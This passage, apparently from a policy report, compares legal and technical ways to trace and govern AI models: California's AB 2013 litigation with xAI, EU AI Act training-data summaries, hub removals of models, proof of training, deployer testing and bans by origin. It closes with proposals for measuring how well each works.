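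xAI has so far failed to stop the law. In early March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend it while xAI's lawsuit continues. He found that the company had described its trade secrets only in general terms and had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he also regarded the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose between products, which made xAI's free-speech argument unlikely to succeed.

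The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI appealed and that the appeal court heard the case on 18 November but had published no decision ten days later. Mondaq thinks xAI's case is weakened because OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty. That is true for the law as written, but being able to post vague statements easily is little evidence of whether a stricter law would expose real secrets.

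### Removals and surviving copies

The effect of hub moderation is harder to measure because the evidence is mainly individual cases. For example, Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5, but another Hugging Face account was still offering it two years later. Runway made the decision to remove it, not the hub, but the hub could have blocked new uploads of the same files by comparing hashes. Converted or quantized copies have different hashes, so the hub would have to compare weights to find them.

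Removal should work better against files with malicious code than against forbidden models, because the people at risk from malicious code don't want to run it. People who want a forbidden model can keep a copy, as one Civitai user did by saving models of celebrities before the hub's new rules took effect. Moderation therefore protects unsuspecting users much better than it restrains determined ones, and a count of removed files would not show whether a hub had done the first or the second.

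### Where the duties stop

These duties stop applying early in the appliance firm's chain of suppliers. The law covers the large developer at the start of the chain if it does business in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. In August AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries, though DeepSeek's got only a D+ on both scales. The AI Office had sent its requests to Asia in the meantime, and they may have helped.

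The lab's tracker doesn't include Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi among either the published or the missing summaries, so their status is unclear. A good summary from Alibaba would be especially valuable because so many models are derived from Qwen.

The small company that fine-tuned the model, next in the chain, did far less fine-tuning than the EU guidelines require for a modifier to count as a provider. AB 2013 may not apply to it either. Shen and colleagues read the final amendments as limiting the duty to a system's original developer, even if someone else has modified the system, although the statute's reference to substantially modified systems leaves some doubt. Whoever quantized the model did no training and may be known only by a username. A regulator can't send a binding request to someone it can't identify, and a court order has little effect on someone in a country that won't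 enforce it.

A lower threshold would cover the small company but not the anonymous quantizer. It would also give the AI Office thousands more modifiers to supervise, when it already lacks the staff to check the best-known developers closely.

Copies of a model create a different problem because, as Casper and colleagues point out, they remain in circulation whatever is decided about the original. An order to withdraw a model therefore has far more effect before release than after. Four members of the European Parliament say the EU's AI Act doesn't cover research and testing, but a Commission spokesman told AFP that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

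### The five approaches compared

| Approach | Whom it binds | What it checks | Which models escape | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers that offer models in the EU or California | Whether a description exists, rarely whether it is true | Small fine-tunes, quantized copies, models from developers that ignore the duty | 80 EU summaries by December 2026, most of them vague |
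| Proof of training | Only developers that volunteer | Whether the declared data and code produced the weights | Almost all large models and derived models | Exact replay of models with up to 1.61 billion parameters |
| Deployer testing | Deployers, through contracts, liability or self-interest | How the application behaves on the tested inputs | Models whose deployers skip the tests, and faults with rare triggers | Large measured differences between models, but no figures on harm prevented |
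| Bans by origin | Government agencies and their contractors | The developer's name or country | Descendants released by another company, and models in private use | Two American bans on DeepSeek, with no public measure of sabotage prevented |
| Duties on intermediaries | Hubs, large modifiers and buyers | Files, metadata, complaints and contract terms | Models on BitTorrent or a laxer hub, and modifiers below the threshold | Individual removals, sometimes with copies still available years later |

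Deployer testing has the shortest legal record of the five. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It has also shelved separate liability rules for AI. Since August 2026 the appliance firm has had to tell customers they are talking to a machine, but that duty does not require it to test the model's answers.

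### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

Proof complements disclosure because it can confirm that the developer trained on the data it describes. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a developer used the data it disclosed and checking whether it also used data it didn't disclose. The second is much harder to check from outside, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. An auditor could check both by replaying the training in full.

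The record also has to be accurate and protected against later changes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) proposes that the training platform produce the AI bill of materials automatically, since people make mistakes when they enter the details by hand.

Shen and colleagues describe a compromise for data that a developer can't publish, in which anyone can submit a text and learn whether it was in the training set. The photographer would find this far more useful than a list of domains if the service also accepted images. The weak point is the definition of a match, because a service that looks only for identical wording would miss translations and paraphrases, and a developer could exploit this.

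For models that receive little vetting, the best combination is probably a good summary for each base model and a rule that uploaders to hubs must name the parent model. The hub could then show the base model's summary and any warnings on the page of every descendant, without needing to know who the quantizer is. Uploaders could name a false parent, so the hub should compare the weights of popular models with those of the declared parent. These measures would give the appliance firm most of the history it lacks without placing any new duty on it, but they would not reveal what the small company added in fine-tuning or whether an earlier developer had used distillation.

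The firm would still have to test its assistant and restrict its permissions. An army could also exclude certain developers and, if parent fields were reliable, models descended from theirs.

None of these combinations stops a person who wants a dangerous model. Against such a person, it matters more whether the developer kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

### Data that would settle the matter

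The reach of the EU summary would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could take the 2,875 models that accounted for about half of Hugging Face's downloads, trace each one to its base model, and calculate the share of those downloads that went to models whose base has a usable summary. This share would be much more informative than a count of summaries, because one popular base model can matter more than fifty obscure ones.

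Researchers can also use the deadlines to test whether the law caused the improvement. Models released just before 2 August 2025 have two more years to comply than models released just after it. If the same developers document the later models much better, the law is probably the reason. Microsoft published summaries for its old models before the deadline, which would make the difference harder to detect, so the comparison should include many developers.

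The AI Office could check whether the summaries are true by picking 30 at random and comparing them with the internal records it can demand. If all 30 were accurate, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one summary in ten was false, since 0.9³⁰ is about 4%. It could publish the result without revealing any company's data.

Hubs could report how many files they scanned, flagged and removed, and how often each removed model had been downloaded. A month later, they could compare hashes and weights to look for copies of the removed models and report how many they found. If most of the removed models had reappeared, lawmakers would have more reason to shift their focus from removal to warnings.

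The benefit of deployer testing is the hardest to establish, because firms rarely publish their failures. Regulators or insurers could collect reports of harmful errors, including which base model the firm used and what tests it had run. They could then compare firms that tested with similar firms that did not, and check whether complaints about different firms came from separate faults or from a base model they shared.
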